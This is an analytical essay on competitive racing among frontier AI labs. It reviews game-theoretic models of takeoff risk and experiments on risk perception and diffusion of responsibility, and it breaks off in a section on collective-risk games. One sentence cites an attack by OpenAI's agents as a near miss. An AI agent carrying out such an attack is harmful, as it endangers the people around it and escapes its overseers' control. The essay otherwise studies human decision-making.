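*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between one lab slowing down and all labs slowing down. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. The risk of catastrophe rises as models improve and falls as safety researchers learn more. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial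 prize, but a catastrophe wipes out every lab's stake.

The inputs are assumptions, four of which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project: there are three labs, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, it has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that chance would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan also assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research and that the prize makes up half of the industry's final value. Gan then sets the reward for finishing early at whatever level makes the labs choose to spend half their computing power on that research.

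Under these assumptions, a common rule that maximised the labs' joint profits would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk from 75% to 6%. Even if the labs gave no weight to anyone else, they would therefore collectively want to go far more slowly than they do in competition.

Gan explains the gap by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. Measured by the cumulative hazard, which adds up the danger over time, the industry as a whole would accept another month for a reduction of 0.25%. A racing lab would demand 8.3%, or 33 times as much:

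- 0.25% makes up for receiving its profits later, as it does for the industry
- 0.5% arises because the lab ignores the protection its delay gives the other two
- 7.5% makes up for its worse chance of winning the prize.

The last figure is so large mainly because Gan chose the reward for finishing early to fit the assumed racing speed, so it isn't evidence of how strongly real labs respond to the prize.

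In the next table, one lab commits to a slower pace and the other two respond in their own interests. When all three race, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research and the risk is 75%.

| Share the careful lab spends on capability research | Share each rival spends | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% (the common rule) | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
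| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Gan correctly concludes that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but it still cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that 18-point reduction would prevent about 1.5 billion expected deaths. A lab that called its own restraint pointless because it achieved only 27% of what a common rule could would be wrongly judging its contribution by its share instead of its size.

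But that much restraint would leave the lab worse off. By Gan's formulas, its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about one in 100, and its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth, even after counting its better odds of survival. Its rivals would also be more likely to survive, and each rival's expected payoff would more than double.

If one of three labs slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab would have without it, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's main example is exactly at this threshold. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result that a careful firm leads others to slow down therefore may not always hold.

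Gan also applies the model to the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. If the labs in the model raised the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, they would also race harder, and the risk would fall only to about 54%. With the same safety effort, a common rule on speed would lower the risk to 4%.

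A common rule reduces risk by less when the danger is smaller to begin with. When Gan assumes a 25% risk at full speed, the rule lowers it to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no reward for finishing early, however large, makes the labs choose the assumed racing speed.

### Whether racing is the best selfish move

People can race even when their situation doesn't reward racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares AI developers to cities hurrying to bring wooden horses inside their own walls before their enemies do the same. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, so the fact that other cities are bringing in horses is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest one.

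Grace argues that two common excuses depend on what the incentives really are. People say that they must impose risks on others because winning matters so much, and that seeking an agreement is useless because their rivals have too much to gain. Everyone moving fast doesn't prove either claim. In an earlier essay for TIME, Grace argued that advanced AI might win the race, in which case rushing could be the losing move even for a selfish player.

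*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models two players who can each build superintelligence or pause. Whoever builds it first decides everyone's fate. If doom is k times as bad as winning is good, a player whose rival pauses should pause too once the probability of doom exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + k). If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. At Amodei's 25%, the player should pause if doom is more than three times as bad.

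Above the threshold the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate if the other will. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing to the rival is worth −1, doom is worth −9, and there is a 20% chance of doom if either player builds. A player who builds while the other pauses expects −1, compared with 0 if both pause. But if the other builds, the player expects −2.6 from pausing and −1.8 from building, so the best choice depends on what the player expects the other to do.

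The strongest reply is that at least some people would benefit from being first. Grace acknowledged in TIME that researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a great deal which company wins, although it may hardly matter to most people. A commenter on the LessWrong post added that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. For someone who values winning as much as they fear doom, the threshold rises to 50%.

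Grace's objection is therefore more persuasive about countries than about companies. Most citizens of the winning country will get a modest part of the prize and bear the full risk of death. Founders and investors could get much more. But if they race for that private prize, they can't also claim they have no choice, because they are choosing to gain by putting other people at risk.

### When the replacement argument makes itself true

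The belief that rivals would go ahead anyway can be self-fulfilling. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found the conditions under which this happens between two profit-seeking firms. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. The firms run no risk while their AI systems stay within what that knowledge can handle, but if either firm gets ahead of it, both face a growing danger of a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm can change its speed at any time and sees what the other has done.

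The analysis focuses mainly on equilibria in which firms respond to the current state of the race. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of this kind. If the danger is high, racing throughout is not an equilibrium, because a leader gains by easing off for a while even if its rival never does. When the danger is in between, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both equilibria. Both firms would prefer the safe pace, but each will race if it expects the other to.

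One of their examples shows that a leader may risk little by testing whether its rival will slow down. The leader keeps to the safe pace until the rival catches up. If the rival then insists on racing, the leader loses 1.5% of the expected profit it would have made by racing all along. If the rival joins it at the safe pace, the leader gains about 7%. On those figures, the leader should slow down if it thinks the chance that the rival will follow is more than about one in six. The mere possibility that a rival will keep racing therefore doesn't show that slowing down is a bad bet.

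Secrecy makes the safe pace harder to maintain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that could hide a new AI model before releasing it could build a longer lead before its rival noticed, so cheating became more tempting. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms could sustain the safe pace only if the delay before release was short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that secrecy makes the race safer, because the teams in their model choose once and can't reward or punish one another. AI companies watch each other and adjust continually, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide on this point, and it is important that the companies can see one another's internal models.

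None of these models can establish how dangerous AI is. Gan's 75% is an input, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know how the danger grows, whereas real developers' estimates of this differ by large factors. The models also differ on whether another competitor makes the race more dangerous. In most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model it does, but Polborn finds that two competitors can be the most dangerous number, because in a larger field a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins. In Gan's model, adding labs makes each lab race harder if the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same, but may make each lab race less hard if every new lab adds its own danger.

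A company that cites the race as a reason to continue therefore has to say how risky it thinks the race is. If the risk is low enough, its rivals may well continue whatever it does, but then it can't also call the danger grave. If the risk is higher, its rivals may be continuing partly because it claims they won't stop.

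## Experiments on how people judge small increases in risk

In most models of races, the players weigh probabilities correctly, but people often don't. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that volunteers judge the same change in a danger differently depending on how it is described and the background against which it is presented. The experiments were mostly about refugees, diseases, electric shocks and modest sums of money, so the results apply to AI only by analogy. But some of the choices were quite similar to deciding whether to let a 10% danger rise to 10.5%.

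### Judging by the share

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked 162 students at the University of Oregon whether a small country should send water-purifying equipment to Rwandan refugees in Zaire. The equipment would keep about 1,500 people alive each day, regardless of the size of the camp. When the camp held 11,000 refugees, the students rated the benefit at 6.46 on a scale from 0 to 8 and chose to send the equipment 93% of the time. When it held 250,000, the rating fell to 4.54 and they chose to send the equipment 59% of the time.

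The equipment would have met 45% of the smaller camp's need for clean water and 2% of the larger camp's. Many students apparently responded to these percentages instead of the number of lives saved. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues had excluded the 17% of students who wrongly thought the equipment would save substantially more people in the smaller camp. They also considered whether fear of riots or reinfection in a large, desperate camp explained the result, but students discounted large camps just as much when other aid had already met most of the need.

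In another of their studies, 165 students imagined running a charity and stated how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. About 65% required it to save more lives when the disease killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same number however many people the disease killed, and their median answer was 100.

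Baron (1997), in *Confusion of Relative and Absolute Risk in Valuation*, found that people would pay less for medical insurance against diseases when there were more incurable patients, even though the number of curable patients stayed the same. Baron thinks people tend to confuse proportions with differences, as children do with other quantities. The same tendency may partly explain why people spend more on a single named victim than on a statistical one. Jenni and Loewenstein tested four possible causes of that preference and concluded that the most important was that rescuers can save a large proportion of those at risk when the victim is identified.

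These people were choosing how to reduce a harm, whereas an AI developer may be adding to one. If people make the same mistake when adding to a harm, 41 million expected deaths will seem minor beside the 820 million already expected. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the perceived size of a war grew with the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.32, so ten times as many deaths seemed only about twice as bad. If this held for AI, adding 41 million deaths to 820 million would feel about one twenty-fourth as bad as 41 million deaths on their own. This is a bold extrapolation, and the distortion nearly vanished when the researchers expressed the same wars as deaths per day.

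People also judge differently when they see options side by side. The students in the charity study first set their minimums one disease at a time, then saw three treatments together, with the expected deaths before and after each. More than 60% ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and only about 16% by the proportion. A chief executive who reads about one model at a time, against the background of everyone else's, is judging the way the students did at first, when they made more mistakes.

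### A new danger and an addition to an old one

People also misjudge probabilities in a fairly regular way. In prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of how people choose under risk, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which can differ from the outcome's probability. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), they estimated these weights from 25 graduate students who each spent three hours choosing between gambles and certain amounts of money. The median student considered a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as losing $14 for certain, although the expected loss was $4.

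For losses, they fitted this formula:

w(p) = p^δ ÷ (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

Here p is the probability of the loss, w(p) is its weight, and δ measures how far the weights depart from the probabilities. The weights equal the probabilities when δ is 1, but the median student's δ was 0.69. For a 1% chance, p^δ is 0.0417 and (1 − p)^δ is 0.9931. They add up to 1.0348, which becomes 1.0508 when raised to the power of 1/0.69. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.0508 gives a weight of about 0.040, four times the actual probability.

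The next table applies the formula to increases of one percentage point from different starting points.

| Increase in the probability of a loss | Added weight | Compared with the true increase of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1% | 0.040 | Four times as large |
| From 10% to 11% | 0.010 | About the same |
| From 25% to 26% | 0.007 | About 30% smaller |
| From 40% to 41% | 0.006 | About 40% smaller |

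Tversky and Kahneman attribute this pattern to diminishing sensitivity: a change matters less the further it is from a natural boundary, such as impossibility. An increase from 0% to 1% makes an impossible disaster possible, while an increase from 10% to 11% makes a possible disaster slightly more likely, so the second increase gets only a quarter of the weight of the first.

By this formula, people give the addition to a 10% danger roughly its true weight and greatly overrate the new danger. People underrate additions only when the starting risk is higher, such as Amodei's 25%. Diminishing sensitivity can therefore explain why one more developer's risk seems slight compared with the first developer's, but not why somebody would treat an increase from 10% to 10.5% as nothing.

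How a risk is described also determines where on the curve a person starts. A company might learn that its model has a 0.5% chance of causing extinction, or that the model raises the world's risk from 10% to 10.5%. Under Tversky and Kahneman's formula, the 0.5% chance has a weight of about 0.025, while the increase from 10% to 10.5% adds only about 0.005. But the formula fits well only between 5% and 95%, and Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them.

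They found more direct evidence by testing 156 money managers at a workshop. Each manager could give up $25,000 they would receive if the Dow Jones index rose by 30 to 35 points the next day, in exchange for an extra $50,000 if it rose by more. In one version, a manager who refused the trade was certain to receive $25,000, and only 32% accepted. In the other, the managers would receive nothing if the index rose by less than 30 points, whatever they chose, and 77% accepted. Although the trade was identical in both versions, the managers were far more willing to add a chance of ending up with nothing when they already faced one.

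In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Kai Ruggeri and colleagues gave 4,098 people in 19 countries the choices from Kahneman and Tversky's first paper on prospect theory. They reproduced most of the original results, though often with smaller effects.

### When fear drives out probability

Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that people feeling strong emotions focus on how bad an outcome would be and think little about how likely it is. His main evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, or a chance of losing $20.

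| Outcome to avoid | Median payment at a 1% chance | Median payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay close to the expected loss to avoid a chance of losing $20, but the amount they would pay to avoid a shock barely depended on its probability. They would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and only $3 more when it was almost certain.

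In a similar test, Sunstein asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Raising the risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 increased the average payment from $71 to $194 when the description was plain, and from $133 to $241 when it was gruesome. The gruesome description seemed to make the students less sensitive to probability, but with only about twenty people in each group, the difference could have been due to chance. Makani et al. (2024) provide some more recent support for the idea, listing several laboratory studies in which people made worse decisions about emotionally charged outcomes, including one on the side effects of medicines.

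Probability neglect predicts that people will overreact to vivid small risks. A leader who felt about extinction as Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants felt about electric shocks would accept almost any sacrifice to remove the danger, so probability neglect alone can't explain why people who expect AI might kill everyone keep building it. It could still weaken their response to an increase in risk, because someone already frightened by a 10% risk is hardly more frightened by 10.5%. Each percentage point of shock risk after the first raised what participants would pay to avoid the shock by only about three cents on average.

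Extinction may also be hard to picture, because it means the death of 8.2 billion people, while a rival's product launch is easy to imagine and may happen next week. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber described three outcomes to British participants: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought the step from 80% to everyone was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%. Most participants therefore gave no decisive weight to the loss of all future generations. This isn't necessarily an error, since the step from 80% to everyone kills fewer people who are now alive.

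People can also ignore differences in probability when they aren't frightened. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) describes a survey about car safety devices. Respondents would pay only 20% more for a device that lowered their risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that lowered it by 4 in 100,000. Sunstein suggests that people see both numbers as small.

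### Ignoring a small risk or overpaying to avoid it

People can react to the same small risk in opposite ways, which an average doesn't show. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), people bid money they had earned in the experiment for insurance against losing $4. At most probabilities, the average bid was close to the expected loss. At 1%, however, some people bid nothing and others bid much more than the expected loss. The researchers then raised the possible loss to $40, which made the expected loss 40 cents, and found the same two clusters. The clusters persisted through 50 rounds, but participants may have had little to learn from, since at 1% a round there is a 61% chance of no loss in 50 rounds.

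Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger's *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2012) tested much larger stakes and much smaller probabilities, yet many people still refused to pay anything while others paid surprisingly large amounts. Participants given only vague information about the probability were less likely to pay nothing, and those who did pay offered more. But multiplying the vague probability by 1,000 barely changed what people would pay, and their level of worry predicted their payments much better than their estimate of the probability did.

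Many people seem to have a threshold below which they treat a risk as zero. Once a risk exceeds that threshold, or worries them for some other reason, they may overpay to avoid it. This helps reconcile probability neglect with the discounting of small additions to risk. Two executives could read the same estimate of half a percentage point of added risk, and one might dismiss it while the other resigned. Neither reaction would show that the executive had calculated the expected loss.

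The threshold may also lead decision-makers to put ordinary business worries ahead of catastrophes. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) found in a series of laboratory studies that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. An AI company that pauses will probably lose customers and staff. If its executives reason like these participants, they will guard against that loss first, even if the expected harm from a catastrophe is far larger.

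People also judge a risk differently when they learn about it from experience rather than by reading about it. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), offered students a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. When students read these odds, 64% chose the certain loss. Other students had to discover the odds by pressing buttons, with each press showing one possible outcome, and only 28% of them chose the certain loss.

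Part of the reason is bad luck in sampling. Students typically tried each button about seven times, which leaves a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time. They also seemed to give recent outcomes more weight than earlier ones. Prospect theory's overweighting of rare events therefore describes choices made from stated odds better than choices made from a short run of results.

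AI executives read estimates of catastrophic risk, but they also watch their companies release one model after another without a catastrophe. The releases are likely to be more persuasive, as the shuttle flights before Challenger were. Yet thirty models that each carried a 1% risk of catastrophe would probably also have been released without one. Experience can never include a past extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Near misses, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents, are among the few experiences that can make the risk seem larger, and the companies did slow down after several of them.

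### One trip or a lifetime of driving

People who judge each exposure to a risk separately may never find it large enough to worry about. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, thought this was why so many American drivers didn't wear seat belts. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* puts the chance of dying on a single car trip at about 1 in 4 million, less than the risk from a year of mowing the lawn. But over a lifetime of about 50,000 trips, about 1 in 140 Americans died in a car accident, and one in three suffered an injury that disabled them for at least a day.

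Slovic and colleagues gave some college students the risk figures for one car trip and others the figures for a lifetime of driving. Fewer than 10% of the students who saw the one-trip figures expected to use their seat belts more as a result, compared with 39% of those who saw the lifetime figures. These were only intentions, and even in the lifetime group most students didn't expect to change.

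Later researchers have used the same idea to encourage people to buy flood insurance. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage, which sounds much more alarming. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports experiments with money at stake in which people bought more insurance when shown the risk over a longer period. The effect lasted while they made repeated decisions and saw the results.

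AI companies mostly assess the risk from one model, or one reporting period, at a time. The studies suggest that their directors would take the danger more seriously if they saw the total risk from all the models they expected to build over five years.

People don't always respond more strongly when asked about a larger total, though. In research described in Baron's review, people would pay little or no more to protect three wilderness areas from logging than to protect one. Yet people who learned that two areas were already safe would pay as much for the third as others would for the first. They seemed to value wilderness in general, with little regard for the amount. A director might likewise think of "AI risk" as a single issue and react to the risk from five years of releases much as they would to the risk from one. Giving the cumulative probability as a number makes this less likely,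 because the director can compare 26% with 1%.

### Executives, doctors and other experts

Students judging imaginary refugees have little reason to calculate carefully, while executives and officials have specialist staff and weeks to decide. But expertise alone doesn't prevent these errors. The money managers made the same inconsistent choices as students who bet on a football game. Tversky and Kahneman also cite a study in which experienced oil executives showed the pattern of risk attitudes their theory predicts, although the gains and losses were hypothetical.

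The best evidence on how people judge relative risk comes from doctors, because drug trials often report it. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) describes a study that presented the same results for a medicine to doctors and patients in different ways. When the results gave only the percentages of patients who survived, the odds of a favourable assessment fell by more than half. The medicine looked better when the results gave a relative reduction in deaths with no baseline. The researchers had expected the doctors to see through the wording, but the doctors were as susceptible to it as the patients.

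Stating the baseline risk does not always stop people from misjudging a relative change. Marcatto, Rolison and Ferrante (2023), in *Communicating clinical trial outcomes*, found that physicians still thought a treatment more effective when its benefit was given in relative terms, even if they also knew the original risk. *Communicating Relative Risk Changes with Baseline Risk* (2014) found that many of its 1,234 lay participants mistook a relative reduction for an absolute one, but they did better when the baseline was a frequency, such as 20 in 1,000, than when it was a percentage. People who were good with numbers made fewer mistakes but also benefited from frequencies.

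In medicine, relative figures usually make a small change in risk look large because the original risk is low. When a developer adds to a large background risk, both relative figures and survival figures make its contribution look small. The contribution would be harder to dismiss if it were stated as a frequency, with an extra half a percentage point described as one more world destroyed out of 200 like ours.

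Business executives may resist thinking in probabilities. James March and Zur Shapira, in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), reviewed interviews and surveys of executives and found that they cared more about the size of a possible loss than about its probability. Executives also distinguished taking risks from gambling, because they believed their skill would let them control what happened after they decided. Amodei's objection to treating AI as a roll of the dice resembles this belief. He may be right that careful training changes the odds, but executives who trust their own control have a reason to lower any risk estimate that doesn't account for it.

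Sunstein is more hopeful about specialists, arguing that regulators can do better than the public because they deal with whole populations. A person may sensibly ignore a 1 in 500,000 risk, but if 200 million people face it, an official should expect 400 deaths. He also expects markets to correct some errors, because a minority of attentive buyers can move prices. Markets could not correct errors about extinction risk in the same way, since no investor could collect on having predicted extinction.

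Organisations can still calculate small increases in risk that their leaders don't feel. Anthropic's rough estimates of expected damages are the right kind of tool for this, but the company publishes its ratings in words. Readers could add up numerical ratings, even though these would also have large errors.

Misperception is also a less convincing explanation for people who have already said how severe the danger is. Hubinger said that AI could kill all humans, gave a probability, and went on working at Anthropic. A clearer description of the risk might change the mind of a director who has seen only the word "low", but Hubinger already had one, so he must have other reasons for staying.

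## Experiments on shared responsibility and on being replaceable

A person who understands how serious a danger is may still add to it because others are adding to it too, or would take over if that person stopped. Economists have tested how much this matters by paying volunteers to do something most people consider wrong and varying how much difference one person's refusal makes. The harms are real but small, such as a dead mouse or a cancelled donation.

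### A mouse or ten euros

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn €10 to let a healthy laboratory mouse be gassed. Of those who decided alone, 45.9% took the money. Others could earn money only by agreeing on a price with a trading partner, and each deal killed a mouse. In a market with several buyers and sellers, 75.9% let a mouse die for €10 or less.

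Other economists questioned the comparison because the traders had several rounds to give in, while the people deciding alone chose only once. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir found that the difference disappeared when both groups decided repeatedly. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman also gave both groups the same number of rounds in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), but they did find a difference. Their participants could earn money by cancelling €1.50 donations for measles vaccines. Over four rounds, 89% of traders cancelled at least one donation for €1.50 or less, compared with 59% of people deciding alone.

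Markets seem to make people somewhat less scrupulous, but these experiments don't show that being replaceable is the reason. Each person could trade only once, so a trader who refused could often reduce the number of deals. Traders also shared the blame with a partner and watched others trade.

### When one person out of eight is enough

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019), Falk, Neuber and Szech isolated the effect of being replaceable. They put 128 people into groups of eight and gave each group eight mice. Group members chose simultaneously whether to take €10, and if anyone took it, all eight mice died. Those who refused got nothing, whatever the others did. Another 124 people each decided alone about one mouse.

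Of the people deciding alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. Every group had at least one member who took the money, so all the groups' mice died, compared with 46% of the mice when one person decided. In a second experiment, participants could keep €10 or let a children's cancer charity have €15 per person. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups, and no group's donation was made.

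Someone who cares only about consequences should take the €10 unless saving the eight mice is worth more to them than €10 divided by their chance of being pivotal. That threshold is €20 at a 50% chance and €100 at a 10% chance.

This can start a chain reaction. Falk and colleagues used participants' choices and beliefs to estimate how much the participants minded the deaths. They estimated that about 9% would kill eight mice for €10 if deciding alone, and about 14% would refuse whatever the others did. The table uses these estimates to show what happens if people first expect the others to act as if deciding alone, and then adjust.

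| Share of the others expected to take the money | Chance that all seven others refuse | Share who then take the money |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 52% | 22% |
| 22% | 17% | 55% |
| 55% | 0.4% | 86% |

By the last row, everyone who weighs the consequences takes the money, although they mind the deaths as much as they did at the start. A few people with few scruples are enough to give the others a valid reason to take it too.

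Real participants didn't get that far in one round, partly because they greatly overestimated their chance of being pivotal. The charity groups came closer when they chose again after learning that somebody had destroyed their donation, and the share keeping the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points. Among people deciding alone, that share barely changed in a second round.

Another version of the charity experiment more closely resembles the situation of AI companies, which can see much of what their rivals have already released. Members of each group chose in turn, knowing what those before them had done. About 95% kept the money when somebody had already destroyed the donation, compared with about 32% when it was still intact.

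The people who chose first could not use an earlier person's choice as an excuse, and 43% of them kept the money, about the same share as among people deciding alone. In the second round, after most of them had seen their group's donation destroyed, 77% kept it. An AI company that holds back once and is disappointed might likewise find it harder to hold back again, even if its rivals would have behaved differently the second time.

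### When a norm blocks the excuse

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested the replacement argument, which they call the "replacement excuse". Their experiments examined whether people were more willing to act selfishly when someone else could take the same opportunity if they passed it up. An early version of the paper (2017) reported that people did not use the excuse where a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Where no such norm existed, they were more inclined to act selfishly if another person could do so in their place.

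In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir write only that their data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse's effect. If they are right, the argument that a rival would do it anyway should be most persuasive where people haven't decided whether the conduct is wrong. Building frontier AI is such a case. Few people would accept the excuse from someone selling nerve gas, but many respectable people work for AI companies, and the public has no settled view on whether they should.

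An excuse for a selfish choice may also weaken the norm against it. *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026) describes a survey experiment, run with Alexander Danzer, in which people chose between money for themselves and lower carbon emissions. They chose the money more often when they could assume that someone else would consume whatever they gave up. They also came to believe that selfish choices were more common and more socially acceptable. The excuse that a product would otherwise go to waste had an even stronger effect. An AI company has a similar excuse once it has spent heavily on training a model, because withholding the model seems to waste the investment.

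### Markets in which nobody can stop the trade

Ziegler and colleagues found that a norm did not hold people back from trading. In their markets, five buyers and five sellers traded units whose only use was to earn them money, and each trade cancelled one of the vaccine donations. The first trades were very profitable, but the last ones gave the buyer and seller only €0.20 to split. The markets differed in how much one person could trade.

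| Limit on each trader | Share of possible trades made | Share of traders who tried to make the least profitable trades |
|---|---|---|
| One unit out of five | 75.5% | 16% |
| Three units out of 15 | 78.3% | 32% |
| No limit below the full 15 | 99% | 83% |

When trading was limited, nobody else could take up the units that a trader refused to trade. Without a limit, others could make every trade that a scrupulous person declined, and nearly all restraint disappeared. Yet when deciding alone, only 9% of the people in the unlimited market would cancel a first donation for €0.20, even though they could then keep the whole amount.

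These traders generally knew that others would disapprove. When Ziegler and colleagues asked 1,022 participants about someone who took €1 instead of donating €1.50, 841 called it socially inappropriate. Participants judged the same act somewhat less harshly in a market. Being replaceable in the unlimited market changed what people did, but participants judged the act no less harshly there than in the other markets.

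This is hard to reconcile with Bartling and Özdemir's result. One possible explanation is that the norm was too mild, since participants on average rated cancelling a donation in a market as only "somewhat" inappropriate. Another is that the traders repeatedly saw others ignore the norm. A norm that stops someone from acting selfishly once may not stop them in fifteen consecutive trades. AI companies are more like the traders, because they repeatedly release models in view of their competitors.

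Ziegler and colleagues checked whether a few unscrupulous people had made nearly all the trades in the unlimited market. They formed groups of people whose concern for the donations was close to average, and told the members this. These groups still made 99.8% of the possible trades. In the original unlimited market, 72% of the more scrupulous half of the traders had tried to make even the least profitable trades.

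This suggests that putting more conscientious people in charge may not make the AI race safer, because they may behave much like the others if the rules leave each of them replaceable. They could still make a difference in ways these traders couldn't, such as by inventing a safety method that rivals adopt.

Economic theory gives some reason to doubt that competition always has this effect. In *The Morality of Markets* (2024), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole model suppliers who care about both profit and the consequences of their conduct. In a more competitive market, a supplier that behaves ethically loses more customers to its rivals, but it loses less profit on each one because competition also lowers prices. In their basic model these effects cancel out, so fiercer competition doesn't change the conduct of profitable suppliers. It can still lower the standards of very ethical suppliers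 and non-profits, which may struggle to survive.

The result depends on competition reducing the value of each sale. But when an AI developer expects the first company to reach some capability to win an enormous prize, that prize may stay just as large as more rivals pursue it. Dewatripont and Tirole's theory is therefore more reassuring about companies selling similar chatbots than about companies racing to build superintelligence.

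### A correct belief or a convenient excuse

Someone in a group of eight who takes the €10 may have reasoned correctly that the mice will die anyway, and would have refused if refusing could have saved them. Or they may have wanted the money all along, and being in a group made it easier to take without feeling responsible. More people would take the money in groups under either explanation, so the basic result doesn't distinguish between them.

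People's beliefs help to separate the two, because someone looking for an excuse has a motive to exaggerate how replaceable they are. In the charity experiment, participants underestimated how replaceable they were. Given how often people kept the money, the chance that all seven others would donate was about 0.2%, and almost everyone thought it was higher. Falk and colleagues also paid 87 outsiders for accurate predictions, and the outsiders' estimates did not differ significantly from the participants', so participants evidently weren't distorting their beliefs about the others to excuse themselves.

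Participants also took the money less often when they thought their own choice was more likely to decide whether the mice lived. About 18% of those who were certain they couldn't save the mice still refused the money, which is consistent with believing that killing is wrong whatever others do.

People can still use a correct belief as an excuse. A better test is whether they will pay to become less pivotal, since someone who cares only about the outcome has no reason to. In an earlier paper by Falk and Szech (2016), also titled *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, people deciding alone could pay to do this. According to Ziegler and colleagues, almost a third paid to make their own responsibility for the result less clear. This is the most direct evidence that some people want an excuse.

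Ziegler and colleagues also changed traders' beliefs about how many others would trade. Just before a trade that offered little profit, they showed some traders an earlier session in which most people had tried to make the same trade, and others a session in which nobody had. The first group expected about seven of the other nine traders to take part, and the second expected between three and four. Among traders who moved first, 70% of those who had seen the active session tried to trade, compared with 44% of those who had seen the inactive one.

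Expecting others to trade therefore made people more willing to trade themselves, but the reason isn't certain. Three or four willing traders would often have been enough for the deal to go ahead, so on a strict calculation the second group had nearly as good a reason to trade as the first. Some people may have been doing what they expected most others to do. In related sessions, Ziegler and colleagues asked traders how likely it was that the next trade depended on them, but the answers did not predict behaviour as the replacement argument implies. The researchers suspect that the question was too demanding.

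The economist Daniel L. Chen proposes a test in which a person's whole decision counts only with some probability, so that the money and the harm either both take effect or neither does. A person who cares only about consequences should then choose the same option at every probability, and so should a person who cares only about duty. Someone whose choice changes with the probability must have mixed motives. In the experiments with mice, by contrast, people who took the €10 kept it even when their choice made no difference to the mice, so a pure consequentialist had good reason to choose differently in that case.

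Each explanation is probably true of some people. If an agreement made refusing effective, those who took the money only because refusing was useless would stop taking it, but those who wanted an excuse would look for another.

### Games about a shared catastrophe

In a collective-risk game, unlike the experiments with mice and donations, the players themselves lose if they don't contribute enough to prevention. Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran the first well-known version in 2008, as a simplified model of dangerous climate change. They put 180 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay up to €4 into the group's common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone in the group kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they risked losing all of it.

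| Chance of losing everything if the fund fell short | Groups that reached €120 | Expected money per student if all paid €20 | Expected money per student if nobody paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

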